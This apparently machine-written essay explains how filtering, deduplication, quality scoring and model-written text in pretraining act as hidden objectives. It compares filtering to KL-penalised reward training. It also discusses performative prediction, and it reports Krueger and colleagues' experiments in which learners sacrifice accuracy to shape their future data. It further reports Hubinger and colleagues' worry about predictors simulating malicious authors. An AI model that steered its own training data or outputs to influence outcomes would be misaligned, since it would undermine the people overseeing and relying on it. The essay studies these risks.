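# Data selection and model-written text as hidden objectives in language model pretraining

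## Next-token prediction and the making of a training corpus

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible continuation. Developers train it in phases, and the largest by far is pretraining. In this phase, the network predicts the next piece of an existing document, and an optimisation procedure adjusts its parameters to give the actual next piece a higher probability. This repeats over trillions of words. The prediction task does not include helpfulness, politeness, truth or any other goal. But developers choose the documents. They discard most of what they collect, repeat the parts they like, and use other language models to score documents, rewrite them and, increasingly, write new ones.

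A *hidden objective* is a property that people selected or wrote the training text to have, and that a predictor of that text tends to reproduce, although no term in the loss function specifies it. For example, if a team keeps only documents that explain things patiently, a good predictor of that corpus will tend to produce patient explanations. Whether "objective" is the right word is open to dispute. One view is that a predictor has no aim beyond accuracy, and another is that whoever assembles the text decides what the model aims at, perhaps without meaning to. The dispute depends on what the loss function measures and what happens to text on its way into a corpus.

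### What the loss measures

A tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, which are strings from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens for Beam, an open-weight model from the company Reflection. Next-token prediction then turns every document into a series of exercises. *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, uses the sentence "The answer is a question" as an example. Given "The", the model must predict "answer", then given "The answer", it must predict "is", and so on. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) formally defines a language model as a conditional distribution $p(x_i \mid x_1 \cdots x_{i-1})$ over the next token $x_i$ given the tokens before it.

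The cost of each exercise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 costs nothing, and the cost grows without limit as the probability nears zero. Added up over a document $x$, these costs come to $-\log p_\theta(x)$, where $p_\theta(x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to the whole document. Now write $D$ for the *target distribution*, the probability distribution over documents from which the training data comes. The average cost per document is the cross-entropy loss, and it splits into two parts:

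$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[-\log p_\theta(x)\right] = H(D) + \mathrm{KL}(D \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

The first part, the entropy $H(D)$, measures how unpredictable the text is and does not depend on the model. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from $D$. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the loss is lowest exactly when $p_\theta = D$.

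Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) rely on this identity to analyze filtered corpora in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*. They assume a model of unlimited capacity, which learns the distribution of the filtered set regardless of what the unfiltered web looked like. Real models fall short of that, so training is better understood as moving a model toward $D$ than as making it match $D$.

Suppose that after a certain phrase the training text continues with word A 70 percent of the time and with word B 30 percent. With natural logarithms, a model that gives A a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of about 0.61. The loss is higher if the probability is too low (0.69 at 0.5) or too high (0.76 at 0.9). If half of the documents in which B follows the phrase are then deleted, the loss formula stays the same, but the probability for A that minimises the loss moves from 0.70 to about 0.82.

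As janus notes in *Simulators*, training on next-token prediction shrinks the gap between a model's predictions and its training examples, whether or not the examples are true. If the training text has word A where word B would be correct, the model still moves towards predicting A.

### One page's way into the corpus

Most developers who publish a model release only its weights, so outsiders seldom learn how a developer would process a given web page, such as a hobbyist's post on grafting apple trees with a menu at the top and advertisements down the side. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI built and released with the data and processing code as well as the weights. Its pipeline is a fair guide to the kinds of steps involved, though the thresholds differ between developers.

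The post enters the corpus through Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots, and probably enters several times, because the archive revisits sites. Ettinger and colleagues used 104 snapshots, dating up to the end of 2024. Their starting collection held 252.6 billion documents, many of them copies.

The next step is text extraction. The archived record is raw HTML, so a program has to separate the gardener's prose from the menu and the advertisements. This is mostly routine, but it involves a mild judgement about which parts of a page count as its text, and developers disagree about which tool to use. Ettinger and colleagues used Resiliparse, whereas the pipeline in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) uses Trafilatura, on the ground that it strips out menus and boilerplate more effectively. *FLUX* (2026) treats the choice as a trade-off between how much text survives, how clean it is and how much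 computing the extraction takes.

Rule-based cleaning is harsher. The Olmo 3 team first dropped any page whose address appeared on a blocklist of spam and adult sites. They then removed documents that were too short or too long, had too many symbols or too few letters, repeated themselves, or contained stock spam phrases. A small language-identification model kept only documents with English text. Together these rules removed 84.6 percent of the collection, leaving 38.8 billion documents. Few people would object to removing pages full of symbols, but the blocklist and the language rule reflect people's value judgements. The language rule would have removed a post on grafting written in Polish, however good it was. The JoyAI-LLM Flash team kept Chinese as well as English and added a classifier for "sensitive content", so a model was used to decide which subjects were suitable for training.

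Ettinger and colleagues then deduplicated the corpus. They first removed exact copies, which were 67 percent of what remained. Next they removed near-copies, such as pages that differ only in a header, and kept the most recently crawled version. Finally, they cut long strings that recur across the corpus. This left 9.7 billion documents, or 3.8 percent of the original count. Other teams order these steps differently. *CuraWeb* (2026) starts with exact deduplication, which reduces 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and then applies a blocklist, which removes only about another 5 percent. The share a filter removes is therefore a poor measure of how strict it is, unless one knows what ran before it.

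Deduplication removes some information about quality, even though it seems the most neutral step of all. Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge that a high number of copies on the web is a weak sign of quality. They deliberately discarded this signal because they planned to start from a corpus with almost no repetition and then repeat the documents they rated highly.

The rating comes from a *quality classifier*, a small model that scores documents so that high scorers enter the corpus and low scorers do not. Developers typically train it to tell a sample of text they admire from ordinary web text, so the model's scores reflect their choice of sample. Ettinger and colleagues also sorted every document into one of 24 topics and ranked it in 20 tiers against others on the same topic. The grafting post is therefore ranked against similar posts rather than physics lectures. The scoring in JoyAI-LLM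 Flash shows more explicitly what its developers value, because it rates each document on factual accuracy, coherence, information density, grammar, thematic depth and safety, among other things.

A corpus can also inherit such judgements from earlier datasets. *OPEN-1B* (2026) uses a corpus that is about 80 percent web text. Much of the corpus comes from two public datasets, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, and *OPEN-1B* relies on their quality filters instead of running its own. It does add a cut-off to FineWeb-Edu, keeping only documents with an "educational" score of at least 3, but the score follows the FineWeb-Edu team's idea of what makes a page educational. The *retention rate*, the fraction of documents that a filter keeps, was roughly 25 percent.

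After filtering, developers must still decide how much weight to give the remaining pages. Ettinger and colleagues trained many very small models (30 million parameters each) on different mixtures of topics and sources, scored each on a suite of benchmark tasks, and fitted a statistical model to predict which mixture would do best. For web text, the chosen mixture leaned heavily towards science, mathematics and software. It raised a larger test model's average score, although scores fell on 13 of the 54 tasks. An algorithm found the proportions, but they depend on the benchmarks, which people chose. When the team swapped in suites that stressed coding, mathematics or question answering, the procedure gave different mixtures, each better at what its suite tested. All of these mixtures probably give less weight to pages on subjects such as apple trees.

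Within each topic, a document's quality score then determines how many times it appears in the training data. Olmo 3 gives an example curve that drops the bottom 40 percent of documents and includes the top 5 percent seven times each, so our gardener's post could be left out or appear seven times. The final training mix had 5.9 trillion tokens. Web pages made up 76 percent of it and came from about 3.15 billion documents. Most of the rest was scientific PDFs and computer code.

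### Midtraining

Pretraining now ends with *midtraining*, a stage in which developers switch from that mix to smaller, more heavily curated sources. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term lacks a standard definition, and treats midtraining as a separate phase after pretraining. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), the objective is still next-token prediction, but the blend of data changes. In the formula above, $L$ keeps its form and $D$ is replaced. Developers usually lower the learning rate (the size of each parameter adjustment) quickly during this stage, which, according to *ReMiT* (2026), can consolidate behaviour the model has already acquired.

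Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, less than 2 percent of the size of the main mix. Only about a quarter of them came from ordinary web pages, all from a high-scoring or science-heavy subset. By the team's labels, about 58 percent were synthetic. Most of the synthetic portion was *model-written text*, meaning text that a language model generated or substantially revised. It included mathematics problems, tidied-up code, worked reasoning and some examples of instructions with responses. For one set, the team had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turn Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions. To decide whether to include a candidate set, they trained briefly on a mix of that set and web text, then compared the benchmark scores with those from training on web text alone. Developers exercise more judgement at this stage than at any earlier one, because they commission text as well as choosing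 among things people have written.

Beam's developers pretrained the model on 23.8 trillion "curated" tokens and then ran two stages of midtraining, so the practice is not limited to one academically oriented lab.

### Base models and the authors inside them

A *base model* is a language model after pretraining and before developers train it to act as a chat assistant. It continues text, so when given a question, it may answer or it may carry on with the story in which someone asked the question. It can still serve as a crude assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the traditional method, which is to give the model a transcript between a user and a helpful assistant and let it write the assistant's next line. One early prompt opened with fourteen sample conversations.

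*Post-training* is the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a base model into an assistant. Developers pursue explicit goals at this stage, reinforcing replies they judge helpful or accurate and discouraging those they judge harmful. A base model has not yet had this training, so any tendency it has towards the behaviour developers reinforce must come from somewhere else. This makes base models the natural place to look for hidden objectives.

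Any such lean would show up as a *persona*, a consistent set of traits, values and style that a model can simulate as the speaker of a text. The *assistant persona* is the helpful AI character that chat models are trained to play. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training mainly selects and refines this persona from among the characters that pretraining supplied.

This vocabulary reflects a view of base models as simulators of many authors. Janus argues in *Simulators* that one should distinguish the network from the characters in its output, as one distinguishes the laws of physics from the people who obey them. The characters have goals and beliefs, but the network would as readily continue text by someone with the opposite ones. Andreas reaches a similar position from an experiment with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its articles came from authors who believe one set of statements,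 a third from authors who believe another, and a third from authors who believe both. He trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles, without labeling who wrote them. From the network's internal state at the fifth statement, a simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas set that state to the average for the first type, 89 percent of the statements that followed were ones that type believes. The network as a whole had no consistent set of beliefs, but it had learned to infer the type of author and continue the text accordingly.

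This is a toy case, and Andreas adds that real models infer their authors much less cleanly. But it shows that, on this view, curation could change how often a model writes like each type of author. When the network wrote freely, 31 percent of its articles fitted the first type, 33 percent the second, and 36 percent only the third, close to the equal thirds Andreas had put in the training data. A corpus builder who discarded most articles of the second type would get a network that rarely wrote like that type unless a prompt called for it.

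## What it means for a predictor to have an objective

Suppose someone discarded most of the articles by the second type of author from Andreas's invented encyclopedia and trained a network on the rest. One observer might say the network now has the aim of avoiding those authors' beliefs, while another might say it has accurately learned a smaller encyclopedia. They would agree about every probability the network gives. Much of their disagreement comes from the word "objective", which people apply to at least four different things in a language model.

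### Four meanings and a test for each

In the most literal sense, a predictor's objective is its *training loss*, which in pretraining is the cross-entropy. One can test whether a tendency belongs to the loss by asking whether it would persist if the corpus were completely replaced. The formula is the same for chess games as for recipes, so a tendency to write about either cannot be part of the loss.

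A *hidden objective* lies in the corpus rather than in the loss formula. Researchers can test whether a property is a hidden objective by training a second model with the same formula, network design and amount of training, changing only what the data filter keeps. If the two models differ in that property over a wide range of prompts, the selection is responsible. The test takes little compute with small models but a very large amount at the scale of a commercial one.

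People also speak of the *goals of a character* that a model simulates. Marks and colleagues give an example from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. In a story that it helped to write, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job and gives her a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues think it is sensible to discuss what David wants, but much riskier to attribute wants to the network. To test whether a tendency belongs to the character, one can change the character without changing the network and see whether the tendency disappears. In this case, the reference should improve if the prompt describes David as generous and uninterested in the job.

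Finally, a predictor may have an *incentive to influence its data*. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a system that recommends articles and is scored on how well it predicts which ones users will click. It can raise its score by predicting better or by changing who uses the service, so that the remaining users are easier to predict. The test for this incentive is whether the system makes a worse prediction now when doing so would make later predictions easier. A system that only predicts will still make the better prediction now.

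### A corpus of games that White won

Suppose a network learns from lists of chess moves after a filter has removed every game that White did not win. In one position, human players choose move A 60 percent of the time and move B 40 percent. White wins half the games after A and a quarter of those after B. The filter therefore keeps 30 games with A and 10 with B from every 100, and a network that fits the filtered data perfectly gives A a probability of 75 percent.

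So the network favours moves that tend to win for White, although its loss function has no term for winning. This counts as a hidden objective because the moves it favours depend on the filter. If the filter had kept only draws, the network would favour moves that tend to lead to draws.

The players' goals do not explain the lean, because the people who played Black in these games were also trying to win. They all lost, so the network will lean towards blunders when it supplies Black's moves. One could fairly describe the network as purely a simulator of chess players, with weak or unlucky ones playing Black, but it simulates those players because the filter kept only games that Black lost.

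The word "objective" may still overstate how strongly the network favors winning. If it writes whole games by itself, White wins all of them, because it writes Black's blunders too. The effect is much smaller against an ordinary opponent: if the network chooses only the one move above and people play the rest, White's chance of winning rises from 40 percent to about 44. An engine built to win would choose A every time and raise it to 50. When two moves win equally often, the filter leaves the balance between them unchanged, so the network has no tendency to finish a won game quickly unless delay loses games.

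There is no incentive to influence anything here, since the games ended before training began.

### Text by an author who was trained on reward

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model as a predictor of what a "camera" will show. The camera is the procedure that turns the world into training data, including the scraping, the filtering and the tokenizer. Deleting the games White lost or drew changes the camera, but the model's task is still to predict what the camera will show.

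In their chess example, an exceptionally strong game most likely came from two exceptional human players in 1990, but almost certainly came from a computer by 2022. A good predictor with recent data should therefore continue such a game as a chess engine would, and people built chess engines to win.

The same reasoning applies to prose once chatbots have written some of it. Post-training pushes chatbots towards responses that get a high reward, which often comes from human ratings. If one such chatbot wrote a tenth of a corpus and people wrote the rest, and a certain level of polish appears in half of the chatbot's documents but only one in twenty of the human ones, then a prompt with that polish has a 53 percent chance of being the chatbot's work. A good predictor should give slightly more than half its weight to the chatbot's way of continuing, including the habits the reward encouraged,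 even though the predictor's own loss has no reward term. Its developers may know nothing about that reward.

When a predictor is trained on text from a reward-trained chatbot, a hidden objective and a character's goal overlap. Reward training shaped the text to score well, which fits the definition of a hidden objective. But the predictor reproduces this property by simulating one particular author, and a different prompt can make it simulate another. Which description fits better depends partly on how much of the corpus the chatbot wrote. If it wrote a tenth, a prompt that looks like a parish newsletter from 1998 should produce text without the chatbot's habits. If it wrote nearly everything, few prompts would, and the habits would look like a property of the model as a whole.

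Hubinger and colleagues offer some evidence that predictors infer such authors. They gave text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, the title "The future of AI", and it wrote an article that ended with a statement that an AI had written it. They take this as a sign that, by the end, the model gave most of its probability to an AI author. This evidence is weak because it comes from a single article, and the model named "Sophia" when asked for the author at the start. The model had also already had some post-training, which they acknowledge may have biased it towards describing itself as an AI.

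They worry about a predictor that predicts an author with bad aims. The predictor could do harm even if it is less capable than that author. They compare it to a human researcher doing their best to write what a malicious superintelligence would write. Trusting that researcher's advice would be unwise, even though the researcher is only human. In this scenario, the network need not aim at anything beyond accuracy.

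### Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski's 2019 story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* is about a machine that answers questions about the future. People act on its answers, so a forecast can help bring about the event it describes. Would training for accuracy produce a machine that favours such forecasts?

John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that by default it would not. A learning algorithm treats data about itself like any other data. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, adjusts a network's parameters to lower its loss on a given dataset, and it does not simulate what the resulting forecasts would cause. He offered the prize to the first commenter who could clearly explain how things might still go wrong.

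Lukas Finnveden, replying to John_Maxwell, traced their disagreement to the source of the training data. If the data is a fixed list of situations and outcomes, forecasts cannot affect the outcomes, and Finnveden agreed that the problem probably does not arise. But developers might instead let the machine make forecasts, wait to see what happens, and adjust it accordingly. Training would then favour versions whose forecasts come true partly because the machine made them. John_Maxwell answered that this sounds more like reinforcement learning than the design he had in mind. Finnveden worried that developers could set it up while thinking they were doing ordinary supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers.

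Forecasts can also become self-fulfilling without any incentive. In the same discussion, Vanessa Kosoy imagined a world with two possible outcomes, A and B. If the machine predicts A, then A happens 99 percent of the time and B otherwise. If it predicts B, then B always happens. The machine estimates how often A occurs, as if its forecasts had no effect, and predicts A at that rate. If it starts by predicting A half the time, A occurs in 49.5 percent of cases, so the estimate falls slightly. The machine then predicts A slightly less often, and the process continues until it predicts only B, without ever comparing a world full of A with a world full of B.

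Demski made a related point about a person who often does what the machine predicts. The person's behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the regularity, and the two together do a kind of optimisation that neither does alone. John_Maxwell also came to accept a version of this and titled his follow-up *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*. A self-fulfilling prophecy is therefore poor evidence of an incentive. Better evidence would be a predictor that gives up some accuracy now to make its later task easier.

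### Training set-ups that expose the incentive

Krueger and colleagues designed experiments around this trade-off. They use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in an algorithm's data caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. For example, if a crash predictor's warnings help drivers avoid crashes, the resulting shift in the data is auto-induced, and in this case welcome. Snowy roads would also shift the data for a predictor trained in summer, but that shift is not auto-induced because the predictor did not cause the snow.

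They also distinguish three senses in which an incentive can exist. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. It is *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way. A *hidden* incentive is present but not revealed, so it does not affect behaviour. This is almost the opposite of the meaning of "hidden" in "hidden objective", which refers to an objective that does shape behaviour.

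Their first test is a prediction problem with two numbers to guess at each step. Both average zero, so guessing zero for both minimizes the expected squared error at that step. Guessing above 0.5 for one number adds at least 0.25 to that error, but it also removes the other number's variance at the next step, which makes that number trivial to predict. A learner fails the test to the extent that it makes this trade.

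The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. An agent that defects always gains half a point immediately and loses a full point at the next step. Training counts only the immediate reward, so the agent should defect. If it mostly cooperates, it has learned to respond to an incentive that the designers meant to hide from it.

Ordinary learning algorithms, including plain gradient descent in the prediction problem, almost always passed the tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth, then randomly perturbs settings such as the learning rate. With large populations and short intervals, learners often failed both tests, although the measure of performance had not changed. Population-based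 training could select learners that benefited from their own earlier sacrifices.

To find out why, the team tried two other set-ups on the prisoner's dilemma. One replaced population-based training with a reinforcement learning procedure that added up reward over several steps. Agents still learned to cooperate, but only when that span was longer than one step, so optimizing reward over a longer span is one cause of the failure. The other set-up had no outer procedure and used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards. An agent that cooperates now has usually just cooperated, so cooperation tends to coincide with good rewards, which can inflate its estimated value. Ten of 30 agents ended up mostly cooperating, but only from a contrived starting point. Without it, the agents always learned to defect.

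Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy, *context swapping*, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's sacrifice benefits another. It brought failures close to the baseline, except with small populations and very short intervals, where cooperation still reached 20 percent in some cases.

They then simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also sped up changes in the users' interests and in the mix of users. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user remained. The extra shift appeared only at accuracies above 60 percent, which suggests that a learner must be fairly accurate before the incentive matters. Context swapping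 did not help here.

The team designed these toy environments to contain the opportunity for influence. They show that a change in the training procedure can expose an incentive while the loss stays the same. They are not evidence that ordinary pretraining has this problem. Krueger and colleagues say the incentive is absent, not just hidden, in supervised learning on independent samples from a fixed distribution.

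### When predictions change the data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a mathematical account of the difference. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. A bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. In place of a fixed distribution $D$, they write $D(\theta)$ for the data that results when people act on a model with parameters $\theta$. The model's *performative risk* is its average loss $\ell$ on that data:

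$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

The parameters appear twice on the right, so changing them can lower this quantity either by fitting the data better or by making the data easier to fit.

Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In a version with simple numbers, a forecast of $f$ for heads makes the true chance of heads $0.6 + 0.2f$. If the forecast is 0.70, heads comes up 74 percent of the time. Retraining on those results gives a forecast of 0.74, which moves the true chance to 0.748, and further rounds converge to 0.75. At that point the forecast equals the true chance, so retraining no longer changes the model. They call such a model *performatively stable*.

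A forecast that overstates the chance of heads can have lower performative risk than the stable forecast. The stable forecast has an average squared error of 0.1875. A forecast of about 0.83 moves the true chance of heads to only about 0.77, but its average squared error is lower, at about 0.183, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. A forecaster that minimises performative risk therefore gives up calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, to influence the coin.

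Retraining alone does not optimise for this better score. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a stable model under certain conditions, including that the data changes only slightly when the model changes. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that stable models can be far from the optimum, and develops algorithms that minimise performative risk directly. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes much of the field as a search for models that perform well on the data they induce. Whether the optimum is desirable is a separate question, and *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) says its wider effects are still poorly understood.

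If $D(\theta)$ is the same for every $\theta$, the stable model, the optimal model and the ordinary supervised solution coincide. This holds in a single pretraining run on a finished corpus. A curator may have replaced the web's distribution with a very different one, but the new distribution does not depend on the parameters of the network being trained. The network acquires the curator's preferences by fitting text it cannot influence, so data selection can produce a hidden objective without creating any incentive to influence the world.

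However, one model's outputs can enter the next model's corpus, so over several generations the data does come to depend on earlier parameters. This resembles the retraining of the coin forecaster, and it can change the corpus a great deal without any model aiming to change it. Hubinger and colleagues note that historical data gives a model no incentive to account for its own influence, but no incentive to ignore it either. The absence of an incentive to account for it is reassuring, but if people ask a deployed model about next year's stock prices and trade on its answer, what the model does depends on how its training generalises.

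### The case for calling it an objective

The argument that selection gives a predictor an objective can now be set out in steps:

1. Training moves a model towards its target distribution, whatever that distribution is.
2. Selecting text for a property makes the property more common in the target distribution.
3. The trained model therefore produces the property more often, including in response to prompts that do not occur in its corpus.
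4. It does so in ways that suit the context. The chess network leans towards one move in one position and a different move in another, and what the moves have in common is that White tends to win after them.
5. A system has an objective if people shaped it by selecting for a result and it tends to produce that result by different means in different circumstances.
6. So selection gives the predictor an objective.

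The first step follows from the cross-entropy identity. The second is true almost by definition if "property" means whatever the filter responds to. For example, a team that wants clear explanations may use a classifier that responds partly to formal vocabulary, which then becomes more common too.

The next two steps are empirical. A network could memorise its corpus and show no bias on unfamiliar prompts, or it could pick up a superficial habit, such as playing an opening that winners often played, without adapting to the position. Researchers have to measure how far a model generalises for each property. The fifth step is a definition, and most of the disagreement is about this step.

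### The deflationary reply

Someone can accept the first four steps and still say that the model is only a calibrated predictor of a different corpus. In the chess example, the network gives move A a probability of 75 percent, and A appears in 75 percent of the relevant games in its corpus. Unlike the coin forecaster, which distorted a forecast to make the coin more predictable, the network has not distorted a forecast to help White. A prompt also changes what a model writes, but Marks and colleagues say that a base model prompted to act as a helpful assistant still functions as a predictive model, merely conditioned on the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that filtering can build such a condition into the training data. If the prompt does not give the network a new objective, the filter may not either.

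Another argument for the reply is that every corpus has some distribution. A model trained on an unfiltered crawl would often write cookie notices, but hardly anyone would call cookie notices its objective. The natural answer is that somebody chose the games because White won them, whereas nobody chose the pages for their cookie notices. On that answer, though, only one of two identical networks might have a hidden objective. This would happen if they were trained in the same way on identical corpora, one of which was filtered while the other came out the same by chance. The term therefore describes both a network's tendency and how the network came to have it, rather than a special mechanism inside the network.

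The comparison with prompts is less convincing because a user can't remove a filter from a finished model, as they could a prompt, to recover its other ways of writing. The chess network was trained on no games that Black won, so it has no examples to draw on when a prompt announces a Black victory, though it might generalise well enough to produce one. If the filter kept some of those games, a suitable prompt could elicit similar ones, and the deflationary description would be more natural.

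Both sides accept the same probabilities, so no measurement of the model's outputs can decide between them. Their choice of words still affects what people expect. People who read that a model has an "objective" may expect an agent that makes plans, accepts short-term losses and resists correction, but training on a filtered corpus doesn't establish any of those traits. Calling the model "only a predictor" suggests that it learned from a neutral sample of human writing, even though filtering favors some kinds of text over others.

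The source of a behaviour also affects how developers can change it. If the behaviour comes from a character, a new prompt may be enough. If it comes from an incentive to influence the data, they need a different training procedure. If it comes from a hidden objective, they need different text, or later training strong enough to outweigh that objective. Developers often measure a predictor's loss on pages held out from the same filtered corpus, but this will not reveal a hidden objective. Those pages have the same lean as the training data, so a model that reproduces the lean perfectly gets the best possible score. To detect the objective, developers would have to compare the model with text that the filter removed, or with a second model trained on a different selection.

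## Why filtering a corpus acts like a reward

In the chess example, keeping only White's wins raised the probability of move A from 60 to 75 percent. The same arithmetic works for any filter and any kind of text, and it leads to a formula from reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a numerical reward for each output and becomes more likely to produce outputs like the ones that scored well. In theory, a model that perfectly learns a filtered corpus is identical to one that perfectly learns the unfiltered corpus and is then trained on a particular reward, with a penalty for changing too much. Real training may only approximate this.

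### What a filter leaves behind

Let $p(x)$ be the probability of drawing document $x$ from the raw text, and let $a(x)$ be the probability that the filter keeps it. A hard filter has a fixed rule, so $a(x)$ is always 1 or 0. A soft filter leaves something to chance. The probability of drawing $x$ and then keeping it is $p(x)a(x)$. Added up over all documents, this gives the retention rate $Z$, and dividing by $Z$ gives the target distribution of the filtered corpus:

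$$D(x) = \frac{p(x)\,a(x)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x p(x)\,a(x)$$

Nait Saada and colleagues write a quality classifier's output in this form, where $a(x)$ is 1 if the document's score clears a threshold and 0 otherwise.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that raw text is 90 percent forum posts, 8 percent textbook prose and 2 percent assistant-style answers (polite, organised replies to questions). A filter keeps 5 percent of the forum posts, 40 percent of the textbook prose and 60 percent of the answers. From 1,000 documents, it keeps 45 forum posts, 32 pieces of textbook prose and 12 answers, so the filtered text is about 51 percent forum posts, 36 percent textbook prose and 13 percent answers.

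Forum posts are still the largest group, but the share of assistant-style answers has risen almost sevenfold. This can happen even if the developers had no interest in assistants, because the share rises whenever the filter passes such answers more often than it passes the average document.

### The reward that the kept text maximises

The derivation needs the exact formula for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions $q$ and $p$ it is

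$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_x q(x)\,\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

If text comes from $q$, this is how much more loss per document a perfect model of $p$ has than a perfect model of $q$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Now imagine choosing any distribution $q$ over documents, with the aim of making the following quantity as large as possible:

$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\ln a(x)\right] - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

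The first term is a reward for documents that the filter is likely to keep. It is zero for a document that is certain to pass and becomes more negative as the chance of passing falls. The second term is a penalty for departing from the raw text. Both terms are averages over $q$, so they combine into one, and $p(x)a(x)$ can be replaced by $Z\,D(x)$:

$$J(q) = \sum_x q(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)\,a(x)}{q(x)} = \ln Z - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,D)$$

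Since $\ln Z$ does not depend on $q$, $J$ is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when $q$ is the filtered corpus's distribution.

The three kinds of text show how the two terms trade off, if a document's chance of passing depends only on its kind:

| Mix of documents | Average reward | KL from raw text | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | −2.78 | 0 | −2.78 |
| Only assistant-style answers | −0.51 | 3.91 | −4.42 |
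| Filtered text | −1.91 | 0.51 | −2.42 |

A corpus containing only assistant-style answers has the highest reward, but it differs so much from the raw text that the penalty outweighs the gain.

Developers use an objective of this form when they fine-tune chatbots on human feedback. They maximise the average reward $r(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the pretrained model $\pi_0$, where $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the optimum is

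$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Setting $\pi_0 = p$, $r(x) = \ln a(x)$ and $\beta = 1$ gives the filter formula. Their appendix nearly makes this substitution. If the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, the optimal model is the original model conditioned on the text being inoffensive. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and describes the result as known in "control as inference", which treats choosing actions as a probability problem.

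A hard filter acts like a reward of zero for documents that pass and minus infinity for the rest. The best distribution therefore gives rejected documents no probability and leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse but should otherwise write as it did before.

### Does this make the filter's score an objective?

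Korbak and colleagues argue from this equivalence that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of fine-tuning. This is nearly the opposite of the view that selection gives a predictor an objective, which the equivalence seems to support. If one maximises reward without the penalty, the optimum is a model that writes only the highest-scoring text, over and over. Other methods that move a model towards a target distribution work well without being equivalent to reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues conclude that these methods work because they match a distribution rather than because they maximise reward.

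The derivation therefore doesn't refute the deflationary reply. The reply also applies to chatbots, since a chatbot fine-tuned with a KL penalty is, at the optimum, a conditioned predictor too. But if the chatbot and the filtered model give the same probabilities, supporters of the reply can't easily say that the chatbot has an objective because of its reward while the filtered model has none.

The existence of a reward that fits a model is not evidence that anyone selected for anything, because some reward always fits. For any two distributions $p$ and $q$, the reward $\ln(q(x)/p(x))$ turns $p$ into $q$. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) shows that any next-token predictor can be rewritten as the optimum for some reward. Filtering is more interesting because developers ran the scoring function before training, so nobody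 has to reconstruct the reward from the model afterwards. Developers can inspect the function, test it on new documents and replace it.

### How a judgement on documents reaches each token

A filter judges whole documents, whereas a language model predicts one token at a time. To connect the two, let $A(x_{\le t})$ be the average acceptance probability of raw documents that begin with the tokens $x_1 \ldots x_t$. The probability that a kept document begins this way is $p(x_{\le t})A(x_{\le t})/Z$. Dividing by the same expression for the text one token shorter cancels $Z$ and gives

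$$D(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\cdot\frac{A(x_{\le t})}{A(x_{<t})}$$

Filtering multiplies each next-token probability by the expected acceptance of the document after that token, divided by the expected acceptance before it. The chess network followed this rule. White won 50 percent of games after move A and 40 percent of games from that position overall, so the probability of A rose from 0.60 to 0.60 × 0.50 / 0.40 = 0.75.

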